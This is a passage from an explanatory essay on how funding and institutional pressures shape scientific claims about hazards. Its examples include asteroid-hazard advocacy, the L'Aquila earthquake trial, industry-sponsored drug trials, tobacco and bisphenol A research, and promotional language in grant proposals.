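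The astronomer Clark Chapman, who attended the meeting, described it in *History of the Asteroid/Comet Impact Hazard* (1998). Many of the weapons researchers had prepared plans for using missile-defence technology against very small asteroids, which arrive often. Chapman and other astronomers objected that these burn up harmlessly in the atmosphere, and that the danger came from objects more than about 1.5 kilometres across. Both groups could gain from alarm, the weapons researchers about small, frequent asteroids that interceptors could target, and the astronomers about large, rare ones that telescopes could find. Chapman refused to be a co-author of the workshop's report. Journalists, whom the organisers had kept out, suspected the weapons scientists of looking for a new enemy after the Cold War. Astronomers who wanted telescopes also came under suspicion.

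In the astronomers' defence, they had proposed a programme that would probably make their subject less frightening. They expected to find about three-quarters of the dangerous objects within 25 years and to learn that none was on course to hit Earth soon, which would cut the hazard to a quarter. Later surveys did much of this. In Scientific American's *Competing Catastrophes*, Alan Harris of the Space Science Institute explained that an impact that kills a billion people roughly once in a million years averages 1,000 deaths a year. Surveys had found the objects responsible for about 90 per cent of that risk and ruled out a collision with them for the next century or so, which left about 100 deaths a year (Harris's published estimate was 91).

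Warning about asteroids also brought scientists little money at first. NASA reportedly had $1.5 million available for asteroid searches in 1992, but less than $500,000 remained when it allocated the money in 1993. The official responsible thought the subject competed with basic research, and other planetary astronomers resented sharing a small budget with it. Chapman reported having no funding to study the hazard and thought many other hazards deserved more urgent attention. But he wasn't a neutral witness, because he had co-written a popular book about cosmic catastrophes.

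Harris and Mark Boslough, a physicist at Sandia National Laboratories, wrote in 2008 that the threat from asteroids was at least a thousand times smaller than that from climate change, yet asteroid specialists had been "much more successful" in conveying their worst cases to policymakers, the media and the public. Two years later, a National Research Council report that Boslough co-wrote found that the inventory of threatening objects, especially smaller ones, would not improve much without far more money. A critic could say that asteroid researchers were looking for their next problem. But honest researchers would also turn to smaller objects after dealing with the biggest asteroids, so the request for money can't settle whether the critic is right.

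More recently, astronomers have sometimes reassured people when they could have kept them worried. In early 2025 they put the chance that asteroid 2024 YR4 would hit Earth in about eight years at 3 per cent, but further work soon cut it to practically zero, as Longreads' *What Happens Once We Spot the Asteroid That Will Hit Earth* (2025) notes. Busiek, writing for the University of California, reported that the asteroid researcher Amy Mainzer feared for the field's federal funding, but also described an extinction-level strike in the next century as quite unlikely.

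### Pressure from both sides at L'Aquila

In early 2009 a long series of small earthquakes frightened people in L'Aquila, a city in central Italy. Giampaolo Giuliani, a laboratory technician who measured radon gas as a hobby, warned the authorities that a strong earthquake might come within a week, probably near a town 70 kilometres away. Guido Bertolaso, the head of Italy's Civil Protection Department, announced that the state would prosecute Giuliani for disturbing the public. He also summoned the Major Risks Committee, an official panel of experts, to meet in L'Aquila on 31 March.

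Bertolaso's deputy, Bernardo De Bernardinis, told a television interviewer that scientists considered the situation good because of "the continuous discharge of energy". He said this before the committee had met, according to Live Science's *L'Aquila Earthquake Scientists Win Manslaughter Appeal*, and earthquake experts later said the statement had no validity. On 6 April a magnitude 6.3 earthquake killed more than 300 people.

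In the trial that followed, prosecutors accused De Bernardinis and six scientists and engineers of giving residents "inaccurate, incomplete and contradictory" information, according to Physics World's *L’Aquila verdict quashed*. Many scientists abroad mistakenly thought the seven were on trial for failing to predict an earthquake. In October 2012 Judge Marco Billi convicted all seven of manslaughter and sentenced them to six years in prison, two more than the prosecutor had requested. Billi wrote that they had taken part uncritically in a "media operation" ordered by Bertolaso, who had described the meeting in similar terms in a wiretapped telephone call. In Scientific American's *California Seismologist Testifies against Scientists in Italy Quake Manslaughter Trial*, Bertolaso said he had wanted to bring some order to the contradictory information reaching residents, not to play down the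 risk.

In November 2014 an appeal court cleared the six experts and cut De Bernardinis's sentence to two years. Residents outside the court shouted "shame" and said that the state had acquitted itself, according to Scientific American's *Seismologists Cleared of Manslaughter for Downplaying Quake Risk*. Italy's highest court confirmed the six acquittals on 20 November 2015, according to *Verdict of the Supreme Court* from INGV, the national geophysics institute where two of the six had worked. Physics Today's *Italian scientists acquitted in L’Aquila earthquake case* (2015) reports that the court also upheld De Bernardinis's conviction.

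Officials wanted calm before the earthquake, and the man who raised the alarm faced prosecution, but afterwards the people associated with reassurance faced prison. These threats were unrelated to winning grants, but simple algebra shows how strongly such threats could affect a forecaster who cared only about personal consequences.

Let F be the forecaster's personal cost from a false alarm, a warning followed by no event, and M the cost from a missed alarm, an event that no warning preceded. If p is the probability of the event, issuing a warning is the cheaper choice when

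p × M > (1 − p) × F, or p > F / (F + M).

If F is 1 and M is 9, the forecaster warns once the probability passes 10 per cent. If angry hoteliers raise F to 9, the threshold rises to 50 per cent. If a court instead raises M to 99, with F still at 1, the threshold falls to 1 per cent. The ground is equally dangerous in all three cases. A forecaster may also decide that it is safest to give the public no advice at all, and many scientists feared the convictions would encourage this.

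### Can government money bias a whole field?

A larger accusation is that public money biases an entire field. Wojick and Michaels (2015), in *Is the Government Buying Science or Support?*, defined funding-induced bias as scientific activity in which the prospect of funding influences the result to the funder's benefit. An agency might want research that protects an existing policy, justifies a new one, or preserves the scientific theory behind its programmes. Wojick and Michaels stressed that the scientists involved are often honest.

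Wojick and Michaels suggested that bias could grow in six stages, a process they called "cascading amplification". In their account, Congress gives an agency a biased research budget. The agency issues several biased calls for proposals and picks biased projects under each. The projects produce biased papers and press releases, journalists exaggerate these, and their coverage reaches the public on a large scale. Wojick and Michaels used climate research as their example and noted that critics had alleged bias at every stage.

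Their paper offers a framework for future research and does not measure the bias. It lists fifteen scientific practices where bias might arise, uses quick literature searches to estimate how much research exists on each, and suggests ways to quantify them. The two men say they "make no specific allegations" against federal funding. They also complain, fairly, that researchers had studied commercial funding much more than government funding.

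They write that specific allegations may be the strongest evidence of bias, but this is a poor test because allegations also depend on who has a reason to make them. Cigarette companies disputed the evidence on smoking for decades, and by this test their persistence would have counted against the scientists who were right.

The cascade also combines growth in coverage with growth in bias, and the two need separating. One budget can lead to thousands of news stories whether or not it is biased, so the volume of coverage is weak evidence of bias. For bias to grow, most stages must push the same way. If alarming and reassuring work start out equally common, and each of six stages multiplies the odds in favour of alarm by 1.2, the odds end at 1.2⁶, or about 3 to 1, so 75 per cent of what reaches the public is alarming. If two of the six stages push equally hard toward reassurance, the odds end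 at 1.44 to 1, or 59 per cent. In the asteroid case, NASA's managers pushed against alarm.

The paper's publisher, the Cato Institute, is a libertarian think tank that favours a smaller federal government, and that position gains support if people believe federal money corrupts science. This is a good reason to ask for measurements before accepting the argument, just as it would be if a federal agency were defending its own grants, but it doesn't disprove any of the stages.

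### Do public funders control conclusions?

One reply is that governments lack the means to buy particular answers. 4gravitons' blog post *Government Science Funding Isn't a Precision Tool* contrasts governments with companies, which can choose researchers likely to agree with them, stay in touch during the project, and publicise the results they like. Grant committees often judge work outside their expertise, and agencies have neither the staff nor the interest to police researchers who change direction. The post accepts that governments have enormous long-term influence over which topics scientists study, whom universities hire and which students enter a field.

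This is a good answer to the charge that a grant buys a finding, but a weaker one to Wojick and Michaels, because the early stages they describe concern budgets and topics. Funders can also build part of the answer into a call for proposals, for instance by requesting research on how best to carry out a policy but not on whether it works. Government agencies that do their own research have more control, as the Long Valley scientists discovered, and some researchers with outside funding report pressure to suppress findings. The reply also depends on independent-minded committees standing between politicians and researchers. In the United States, the executive order of August 2025 reduced those committees to an advisory role.

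Another reply, made in a post on the environmental news site Grist, is that climate scientists would attract more money by calling the climate poorly understood than by saying, as they do, that they understand it quite well. The post adds that rivalry makes a conspiracy unworkable. Two scientists who exaggerate the uncertainty together might each gain 20 per cent more funding, but one who proves the other's work worthless could take all of the other's funding, a gain of 100 per cent.

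Declaring a question closed weakens the case for funding more research on it, but a field can be sure that a hazard is real and still be unsure how bad it will be, or when and where it will occur. That combination may attract more funding than either complete ignorance or complete knowledge. It may also describe the evidence accurately, so finding it in a grant application doesn't show whether the prospect of funding influenced the applicants' claims.

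Whether rivals gain by exposing each other's exaggerations depends on what happens to the total budget. Suppose two groups receive $1 million each. If they exaggerate together, they get $1.2 million each, but if one exposes the other, it gets the full $2 million. If the exposure convinces the funder that the whole hazard is minor, however, the budget may shrink. Once it falls below $1.2 million, even a group that gets all of it would have done better to keep quiet. Rivals should therefore be good at catching a faulty measurement but worse at catching an exaggeration that benefits everyone in the field. Scientists in neighbouring fields who compete for the same money have more reason to object to such an exaggeration, as the planetary astronomers did.

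The fact that scientists need grants answers only one of the questions in the table. At Mammoth Lakes, people who relied on it alone would have expected exaggeration, but the documented pressure was on the scientists to say less. It also gives no reason to expect that scientists in some fields tend to understate their results. Someone who suspects a warning is inflated should be able to say who would pay more for a more alarming one and who would punish the scientist for issuing it. Where those pressures conflict, the table can't show which is stronger unless their effects have been measured.

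## How much an interested sponsor changes the findings

The best measurements of funding effects come from medicine, where companies and public bodies often test similar treatments and most published trials name their funders. A company that sponsors a drug trial usually wants evidence that the drug works, much as a company whose chemical is under suspicion wants evidence that the chemical is safe. The medical figures are therefore a reasonable starting point for judging industry claims that a product is safe. They are a much weaker guide to warnings from scientists who compete for public grants, because a grant agency seldom gains from one particular answer as directly as a manufacturer does.

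### The Cochrane review of sponsored studies

*Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues, 2017) combined 75 papers that each compared company-sponsored studies of drugs or medical devices with studies with other funding. It is the latest version of a review written for Cochrane, an international organisation that assesses medical evidence. The 75 papers covered more than 8,000 trials, according to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*.

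| Sponsored studies compared with others | Ratio | 95% interval | Papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Results on efficacy favour the product | 1.27 | 1.17 to 1.37 | 25 |
| Conclusions favour the product | 1.34 | 1.19 to 1.51 | 29 |
| Results on harms favour the product | 1.37 | 0.64 to 2.93 | 4 |
| Conclusions agree with the study's own results | 0.83 | 0.70 to 0.98 | 6 |

A ratio of 1.27 means that if 50 of every 100 independently funded studies favoured a product, about 64 of every 100 sponsored ones would. The 95 per cent interval is the range of ratios that fit the data reasonably well. If it includes 1, the data are compatible with no difference. The figure for harms is the most relevant to judging hazards, but it is based on four papers and is inconclusive.

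The reviewers also checked whether the sponsored studies used worse methods. Standard checks for risk of bias include whether a trial assigned patients to treatments at random, whether staff could foresee the next assignment, and whether the report left out planned outcomes. The sponsored studies did not differ from the other studies on these points, and they did better on blinding (keeping patients or staff from knowing who received which treatment). The reviewers concluded that there is an industry bias the standard checks can't explain. So a sponsor may have affected a study's findings even if a reader finds no fault in its methods.

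The ratios don't show that sponsorship caused the favourable results, because companies may test more promising drugs, as Krimsky warned. The pattern also varies between fields. The study protocol *Association of industry sponsorship and positive outcome in randomised controlled trials* lists eleven studies of surgical research, of which five found an association with industry funding and six did not.

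### The same drugs with different sponsors

In *Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy* (2024), the health economist Tamar Oostrom removed the effect of firms picking better drugs by comparing trials that tested the same pairs of antidepressants or antipsychotics but had different funders. For instance, Wyeth, which made the antidepressant Effexor, was the only funder of fourteen trials that tested it against Eli Lilly's Prozac. Effexor did better in twelve of those trials, but in only one of the three with other funding.

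In trials sponsored by the maker of paroxetine, another antidepressant, an average of 47 per cent of patients responded to the drug and 31 per cent to a placebo, a gap of 16 percentage points. In the other paroxetine trials, 25 per cent responded to the drug and 23 per cent to the placebo, a gap of 2 points. The effect of sponsorship is the difference between these gaps, or 14 points. Because both gaps compare the same drug with the same rival, neither a better drug nor a weaker rival can explain the difference. Oostrom found that companies do tend to fund trials of better drugs and choose weaker rivals, so simpler comparisons mix the effects of these choices with the effect of sponsorship on a given test.

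Across 509 published trials, a drug's average lead over the placebo or the weakest drug in the trial was 0.35 standard deviations, a unit that allows comparison across different symptom scales. Sponsorship by the drug's maker added 0.17, which is 49 per cent of the average lead, so "49 per cent more effective" doesn't mean that 49 per cent more patients got better. The sponsorship effect fell to 0.10 when larger trials were given more weight, and for antipsychotics alone it was too uncertain to distinguish from zero. It was 0.25 for pairs of treatments whose trials all had industry funding and 0.16 for pairs that included trials without it, as one would expect if rival companies were pushing results in opposite directions.

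Oostrom then looked for the cause and found that sponsored and unsponsored trials of the same pair were similar in length, dose, number of patients and severity of illness. These visible design features explained only an estimated 4 per cent of the effect, though the true share could plausibly be as high as 45 per cent.

Publication bias explained more of the sponsorship effect. Sponsored trials were more likely to be published when the sponsor's drug had done well, while for drugs without a sponsor the result made little difference. When Oostrom added data from 77 unpublished trials, the sponsorship effect fell by 20 per cent. But many more trials were missing, as the data included results for only 23 per cent of the 163 suitable antidepressant trials registered between 2006 and 2010.

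The importance of the missing trials depends on what they would have found. If each known unpublished trial represents four, the sponsorship effect falls by about half. If every trial in the data represents four, and all the missing ones resemble the known unpublished ones, it falls by about 90 per cent. That last assumption is severe, since it means funders hid three trials for each one that came to light. Non-publication therefore accounts for at least a fair part of the effect and perhaps nearly all of it. In *Sponsorship effect*, an interview with Drug Discovery News, Oostrom said that manipulation of results could not be ruled out as a cause of the rest.

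Public registration should help if hidden trials are the problem, because it makes trials harder to hide. From 2005, a group of leading medical journals refused to publish new trials unless researchers had registered them before enrolling patients. Registration lets outsiders see that a trial took place and ask what happened to it, though it doesn't force anyone to publish. If the entry names the planned outcomes, outsiders can also see whether the researchers later switched to different ones.

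The sponsorship effect was 0.22 standard deviations in trials published before journals required registration and about 0.07 afterwards. Other things changed in that period, including a 2007 American law that required many trials to report their results, so we can't attribute the whole drop to registration. Registration is still the best-supported safeguard. Journals have no equally firm rule for animal studies of toxic chemicals, where a company can more easily repeat a test and publish the version it prefers.

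### Trials within the same meta-analysis

Psychiatric drugs may be unusual, because doctors rate the symptoms by judgment and many companies sell competing products. A Danish-led project, COMFIT (Commercial Funding in Trials), covers a wider range of medicine. It uses meta-analyses, which pool results from several trials of similar treatments, and compares the commercially funded trials in each one with the others. Nejstgaard, Clayton and colleagues describe the database of 554 meta-analyses and 4,936 trials in *Association Between Commercial Funding and Estimated Intervention Effects in Randomized Trials*. More than a third of the trials did not report who paid for them.

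The project measures the difference as a ratio of odds ratios. Suppose the odds of death with a drug are 0.80 times the odds without it in independently funded trials, and 0.72 times in commercially funded trials. These two numbers are odds ratios, and dividing the commercial one by the independent one gives 0.72 / 0.80 = 0.90. A value below 1 means that commercially funded trials show a larger benefit.

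The preliminary COMFIT result was 0.90, with a 95 per cent interval of 0.84 to 0.96. It came from only about a fifth of the trials, those in the largest of the 17 studies that supplied the data. The research centre leading the project expected to publish the main analysis in 2026, according to Cochrane Denmark & CEBMO's *Annual Report 2025*.

In *Commercial funding and estimated intervention effects in randomized clinical trials*, Nejstgaard, Laursen and colleagues (2023) pooled eight published studies of this kind and found a ratio of 0.95, with an interval of 0.85 to 1.06, which is compatible with no effect. The ratio was 1.06 in studies that classified trials only by whether they had commercial funding, and 0.88, with an interval of 0.79 to 0.97, in studies that classified them by whether the funder was likely to have influenced the trial. The researchers had planned this split in advance,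 which makes the difference more believable, but they wanted others to confirm it.

The split fits the Danish trial agreements, in which companies usually restricted publication if they ran the trial but usually did not if they only contributed to it. Company control seems to be common. Lundh, Krogsbøll and Gøtzsche (2012), in *Sponsors' participation in conduct and reporting of industry trials*, examined 69 industry-sponsored trials from The Lancet and found only one in which academic authors entered the data without the sponsor or a contractor.

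The small effect in COMFIT, a ratio of 0.90, is consistent with the Cochrane figure of 1.27. COMFIT measures how large a benefit appears, while Cochrane counts how often a study favours the product. Trials often finish close to the line between a clear success and an unclear result, so a small change in the apparent benefit can move many of them across it.

*Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* (Siena, Papamanolis and colleagues, 2023) examined 600 of the most-cited recent trials. Industry had helped to fund 409 of them, and 364 of those, or 89 per cent, reached conclusions that favoured the sponsored treatment. It is hard to tell from this figure how much sponsorship changed the findings, because the study gives no matching rate for treatments without an industry sponsor. Doctors are also more likely to cite trials of treatments that work, so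 a list of the most-cited trials would contain many successes even if no sponsor had biased its trial. Siena and colleagues wrote that their results do not necessarily prove industry bias.

Their figures on openness are more informative. A full protocol was available for 92 per cent of the trials funded only by industry, compared with 72 per cent of the rest, so outsiders could usually learn what a company had planned to do. But they could almost never repeat the analysis, because data were available to others from only one of the 303 industry trials, compared with 15 of the remaining 297.

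### Company reassurance about drinks, smoke and plastics

Research on food and drink shows a similar pattern. Katan (2007), in *Does Industry Sponsorship Undermine the Integrity of Nutrition Research?*, discussed a study of 206 papers on the health effects of milk, soft drinks and fruit juice. The odds of a favourable conclusion were four to eight times higher when the drink's makers had paid for all the work. Among experiments on people or animals, none of the 16 with only industry funding reported an unfavourable result, compared with seven of the other 19. If funding made no difference, the chance that all seven unfavourable results would fall in the second group would be less than 1 per cent.

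The contrast was even sharper for passive smoking. Deborah Barnes and Lisa Bero compared 106 reviews of the evidence in *Why Review Articles on the Health Effects of Passive Smoking Reach Different Conclusions* (1998). Of the 31 reviews whose authors had ties to the tobacco industry, 29 concluded that passive smoking was not harmful, compared with 10 of the other 75. The quality of the review, its date and whether it had been peer reviewed did not explain the difference.

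These were reviews, so the authors could all have read the same studies. Their disagreement must have come largely from which studies they included and how they interpreted them. The tobacco companies may have changed some authors' minds or hired people who already doubted the danger. Either way, counting the reviews would have misled a reader, because more than a third called passive smoking harmless and people with ties to the industry wrote most of those.

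Companies sometimes have a private estimate that is more cautious than the public one. David Michaels of George Washington University (not the Michaels who co-wrote the Cato paper) gave an example at a workshop recorded in the National Academies' *Example of Funder Influence on Health Research* (2023). In 2002, West Virginia followed the advice of a consulting firm hired by the chemical company DuPont and set a safe level of 150 parts per billion in drinking water for a chemical DuPont used. DuPont's own internal limit was one part per billion. The federal environment agency later advised a limit of 70 parts per trillion, more than 2,000 times stricter than the state's. Michaels is a committed critic of such firms and has testified without pay against another company, but the gap between DuPont's limit and the state's doesn't depend on his opinion of anyone's motives.

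Bisphenol A is harder to judge. Manufacturers use it in hard plastics and the linings of food cans, and it can act like the hormone oestrogen. *An Extensive New Literature Concerning Low-Dose Effects of Bisphenol A* (Frederick vom Saal and Claude Hughes, 2005) counted 115 animal studies of low doses. Of the 104 studies with government funding, 94 reported a significant effect, while none of the 11 with industry funding did.

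Vom Saal and Hughes gave the choice of animals as part of the explanation. Some of the studies that found no effect had used a strain of rat that responds weakly to oestrogen. A good experiment includes a check for this, in which some animals are given a known oestrogen. If those animals don't respond either, the experiment could not have detected an effect of bisphenol A, and its negative result means very little.

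Vom Saal had published some of the early work reporting low-dose effects, so he was not a neutral counter. Any significant effect also counted as a positive finding. A laboratory that measures dozens of things in each animal will find some differences by chance, and journals may be more willing to publish those than null results. The 94 positive studies are therefore weaker evidence of danger than one would think from the total, and the 11 negative studies are also weaker evidence of safety.

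American government agencies later tried to settle the matter with a joint project called CLARITY-BPA. A Food and Drug Administration laboratory gave rats a wide range of doses and ran the standard safety tests. Fourteen university groups with government grants studied animals or tissue from the same experiment, without knowing which dose each animal had received. The laboratory's part of the study, published in 2018, found minimal effects. Several of the university groups reported effects, some at the lowest dose.

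No manufacturer paid for either part, and the animals came from one experiment, but the two sides still disagreed. The university groups measured things that the standard tests leave out, such as changes in the brain. They were also more willing to accept an effect that appeared at a low dose but not at a higher one, which regulators tend to attribute to chance. Some of the contrast that vom Saal and Hughes attributed to funding may therefore have come from different research traditions. The dispute has continued. In 2023 the European Food Safety Authority cut its tolerable daily intake of bisphenol A by a factor of 20,000, whereas the American agency had said in 2018 that the authorised uses were safe.

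### Favourable results without false data

A sponsor can favor its product in many ways without fabricating data, including by choosing what to compare it with. A new drug will look better against a placebo or a weak rival than against the best existing treatment, even though the result is true. With a suspected hazard, a sponsor can compare exposed people with others who are also exposed. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues, 2025) identifies this problem in experiments that ask people to leave a social media platform for a few weeks. The volunteers have already used the platform for years and still live among people who use it, like a non-smoker in an office full of smokers.

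The choice of dose can have the same effect. Too little of a rival drug makes it look ineffective, and too much makes its side effects look worse. In tests of a suspected poison, a short exposure or an insensitive animal favours the manufacturer. Arguments about dose can be hard for outsiders to settle. Oostrom describes a trial backed by Pfizer, which made the antidepressant Zoloft, that found the herbal remedy St John's wort ineffective against major depression. Its researchers complained that earlier, favourable trials had compared the herb with inadequate doses of antidepressants. Critics replied that the Pfizer-backed trial had enrolled patients too ill to be expected to benefit from the herb.

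The choice of outcome gives a sponsor even more room to influence the findings. Twitter studied whether fact-checking notes reduced the spread of misleading posts, but counted only sharing after a note appeared. Bak-Coleman and colleagues object that most of the sharing had already happened by then, so the notes had much less effect on the total.

They also accuse Meta, which owns Facebook, of using different standards of proof for benefits and harms. In one study of well-being, Meta accepted results with a p-value below 0.1. (A p-value is the chance of seeing a difference at least that large if there were no real effect.) Its studies of the 2020 American election, conducted jointly with academics, used a stricter standard. People who left the platform cast 2.6 per cent fewer votes for Donald Trump, with a p-value of 0.015. After a correction for the number of outcomes tested, the p-value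 rose to 0.076, and the researchers reported no significant effect. That correction is good practice, so the complaint is valid only against the looser standard Meta used for evidence of benefits.

A company can also withhold a result, or publish it and describe it favourably. Favourable wording is the easiest of these to detect, because readers can check it against the published numbers. *Industry-supported meta-analyses compared with meta-analyses with non-profit or no support* found that 40 per cent of the industry-supported analyses recommended the experimental drug without reservation, compared with 22 per cent of the others. That difference could have been due to chance, but the same researchers had earlier found a clear difference when they matched analyses of the same drugs and diseases.

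After independent scientists find harm, a company can pay for a new analysis of their data. Michaels described how consultants for diesel engine makers obtained the data from government studies of lung cancer in miners, changed the parameters and turned a positive result negative. Reanalysis is normal in science and sometimes exposes real errors. A reader should ask whether the changes make sense on their own and whether the consultants would have reported an analysis that confirmed the original finding.

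### Holman and Bruner's model of selection by funders

All of these methods require somebody to make a choice that favours the sponsor. Bennett Holman and Justin Bruner (2017), in *Experimentation by Industrial Selection*, used a computer model to show that a company can shift a whole field without anyone in it making such a choice. The simulated scientists try to learn which of two treatments is better, and they share their results honestly. Some of them use methods that happen to make the company's product look better than it is. The company gives money to those scientists and otherwise leaves them alone. The funded scientists can then do more experiments, and newcomers tend to adopt the methods of the most productive laboratories.

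A simplified version with invented numbers shows the combined effect of the steps. Suppose a solvent damages the liver, and 100 scientists study it. Half use a short test that detects the damage in 10 per cent of studies, and half use a long test that detects it in 80 per cent. Each scientist does one study a year, so 45 of the 100 studies find harm. The manufacturer then pays 25 of the scientists who use the short test to do four extra studies each. When the scientists retire, their replacements are divided between the two tests in proportion to how many studies used each.

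| | Scientists using the short test | Studies a year using it | Studies that find harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the manufacturer's money | 50 of 100 | 50 of 100 | 45% |
| With the money | 50 of 100 | 150 of 200 | 28% |
| One generation later | 75 of 100 | 175 of 200 | 19% |
| Two generations later | about 88 of 100 | about 188 of 200 | 14% |

The solvent is equally harmful throughout, and nobody has changed a method, hidden a result or written a misleading sentence. The scientists could truthfully say that the money did not influence them. Asking them to declare their funding would not fix the problem, because by the second generation most users of the short test have never received any of the money.

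Holman and Bruner had in mind a real case from the 1980s, when many doctors gave heart-attack patients drugs to suppress irregular heartbeats, assuming this would prevent deaths. Companies supported researchers who judged the drugs by their effect on the heartbeat, and by that measure the drugs worked. By 1989, a large publicly funded trial that counted deaths had found that patients on two of the drugs were dying more often than those on a placebo.

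The model also shows a limit of the better statistical comparisons. In the solvent example, a study that compared sponsored and unsponsored tests of the same length would find no funding effect, because the short test misses the damage equally often whoever pays. Matching studies by method removes unfair comparisons, but it also hides any influence funding has on the findings through the choice of method. Readers can correct for this by asking which method is better able to detect the harm and giving the short tests little weight, however many there are.

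A foundation or public agency could push a field toward finding danger through the same mechanism, if it always picked scientists whose methods tend to find it. Researchers have done much less to measure whether public grants do this than to measure the effects of company funding.

### Research used as a distraction

A sponsor can also pay for sound research on other causes of the harm its product does. According to Michaels, the tobacco industry sent doctors a newsletter with stories such as "Lung Cancer Rare in Bald Men". The industry stated its purpose in a memo: "doubt is our product". Bak-Coleman and colleagues add that tobacco companies promoted research on the link between asbestos and lung cancer, which is real, and that Coca-Cola paid for extensive work on lack of exercise as a cause of obesity. A reader could find every asbestos paper correct and still underestimate the danger of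 cigarettes.

The same researchers looked for a similar pattern in studies of social media. *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research* (Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues, 2026) examined 295 papers from Science, Nature, PNAS and related journals. Of these, 49 per cent had at least one author with a recent tie to Meta, Google, Microsoft or X that the journal's rules required the author to disclose. The paper itself revealed a tie in only 20 per cent of cases. Of the papers that declared no competing interests, 42 per cent had such a tie.

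The ties were more common than average in research on how people share misinformation, which often tests ways of getting users to behave better, and rare in research on how the platforms work. This pattern could have arisen because the companies preferred to draw attention to their users, because they gave out data for the first kind of study and refused it for the second, or because critics of the platforms did not want the companies' money. Bak-Coleman and colleagues accept that they can't show definitively that funding redirected attention.

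They also estimate that at most one in five of the papers was free of industry influence, once the ties of editors and reviewers are counted. This claim goes further than the data. A tie could be a paper written with a company employee several years earlier, or a grant from Microsoft to someone who now studied Twitter, and they did not test whether papers with ties reached different conclusions from those without. The study is good evidence that disclosure in this field is poor, but it doesn't measure how far the findings are off, so it can't be used to decide how much to discount them.

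### Is a funding effect a bias?

Some philosophers of science think the idea of funding bias is a mistake. Roig-Loscertales (2026) argues in *Is there a funding bias in biomedical research?*, published in Theoria, that nobody has identified a clear mechanism for it or produced compelling evidence that industry money introduces a systematic error. Roig-Loscertales also contends that industry influence is not a distinct kind of bias under Cochrane's own definition. The article calls for researchers to drop the notion of funding bias and stop treating private funding as "a form of original sin".

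This is partly right, because we can't tell from a funding effect alone which group of studies is nearer the truth. Companies may run better trials in some respects, as the Cochrane figures on blinding suggest. When the cause of a funding effect is known, it usually has a name already. If a company withholds unfavorable results, the problem is publication bias, and if it tests its drug against a weak rival, the published answer may be correct but of little use to a patient choosing between the best treatments. We can explain both problems without an error unique to industry funding.

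The claim about mechanisms is harder to accept. Oostrom compared trials of the same drugs and traced a good part of the difference to trials that sponsors did not publish. Even if each published trial were free of error, a doctor who relied on all of them would still think too highly of the drug. For someone who has to act on the published evidence, that is an error, whatever we call it. The passive-smoking reviews are also difficult to explain away, unless the industry's authors were right and nearly everyone else was wrong.

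The objection is useful in practice because, if sponsors affect the evidence through particular choices, readers can look for those choices. Under the 2025 edition of CONSORT, a set of guidelines for reporting trials, a report should name the funder and describe its role in the trial's design, conduct, analysis and reporting, according to *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration*. A company-funded trial deserves much less suspicion if researchers registered it in advance, compared the product with a fair rival and analysed the results without the company's help than if the company controlled it from start to finish.

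Research on hazards can use industry money in the same way. Although Michaels criticized corporate science, he praised the Health Effects Institute, which studies air pollution with funds from both the US Environmental Protection Agency and the car industry. He thinks polluters should pay for research on their products but have no control over it. Preventing the kind of selection that Holman and Bruner described would mean giving polluters no say in which scientists get the money.

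## How much competition for grants changes what scientists claim

Researchers can measure how company funding affects drug trials because many trials have no company funding. Scientists who depend on public money are harder to study. Nearly every volcanologist has a grant, hopes to win one, or works for an agency that must justify its budget, so researchers have almost no volcanologists without those pressures to compare them with. The few exceptions are people like Giampaolo Giuliani, who measured radon near L'Aquila as a hobby, and they differ from professionals in much more than funding.

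Researchers have therefore compared, for example, winning proposals with rejected ones, papers with the proposals that won funding for them, and press releases with papers. Most of this work is about wording. There is much less evidence on whether grants change how large a danger scientists report.

### Promotional words in grant proposals

The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds medical research in the United States, publishes abstracts of the projects it supports. In *Trends in the Use of Promotional Language (Hype) in Abstracts*, Millar, Batalo and Budgell (2022) searched 901,717 of these abstracts, from 1985 to 2020, for adjectives that praise or dramatise research. They listed the adjectives whose frequency had changed significantly, read examples in context, and kept those that a writer could often delete or replace with a neutral word without losing information. This left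 139 adjectives, including "novel", "critical" and "groundbreaking", of which 130 had become more common. The share of abstracts containing at least one of the 139 rose from 72 per cent in 1985 to 97 per cent in 2020.

Ten of the adjectives dramatise a problem, among them "alarming", "devastating" and "dire", but the biggest gains were in words for novelty and importance. The growth may have been smaller than it looks, because the researchers judged each adjective by how applicants used it in 2020 and so could have missed words that were used the same way in 1985 but later went out of fashion.

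Applicants may have been copying the funder. After commentators raised this possibility, *Trends in the Use of Promotional Language (Hype)* (Millar, Batalo and Budgell, 2022) examined the NIH's own calls for proposals. *Promotional Language (Hype) in Abstracts of Publications* (2023), by the same team, reports that the calls used 138 of the 139 promotional words, with similar trends. One call from 2020 asked applicants about their "creative, groundbreaking, paradigm-shifting, or transformative research", so it seems unfair to hold the word "groundbreaking" against an applicant when the funder used it first.

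The NIH archive contains only successful applications, so it can't show whether promotional words help applicants win funding. *Promotional language and the adoption of innovative ideas in science* (Peng, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) also examines rejected proposals. It covers 13,520 applications to the Novo Nordisk Foundation, a large Danish philanthropy, and, from one American university, 2,649 to the NIH and 561 to the National Science Foundation. In the typical proposal, about one word in every 100 was among the 139 promotional words. At the foundation, an extra one per 100 was associated with 46 per cent higher odds of funding, after adjustment for the applicant's age, gender, publications, past grants and other factors. The predicted chance of success rose from 11 per cent for the least promotional proposals to 21 per cent for the most. The American proposals showed a similar pattern.

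Qiu, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *Use of Promotional Language in Grant Applications and Grant Success*, looked only at biomedical proposals, 9,096 submitted to the foundation and 2,439 to the NIH. Each extra promotional word per 100 multiplied the odds of funding by 1.47 at the foundation and 1.51 at the NIH. Much the same team used the same foundation's applications from the same years, so this is not an independent confirmation.

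These ratios sound large because they are for one extra promotional word per 100, which would double the usual amount. Funded proposals to the foundation averaged 1.02 per cent promotional words and unfunded ones 0.98 per cent, a difference of only about one word in a proposal of average length. A more realistic increase is 0.4 percentage points, the standard deviation (roughly, how far a typical proposal is from the average). That increase multiplies the odds of funding by 1.47^0.4, or about 1.17, which would raise a 17.4 per cent chance to just under 20 per cent. The applicant's publications and past grants explained far more of the difference between success and failure.

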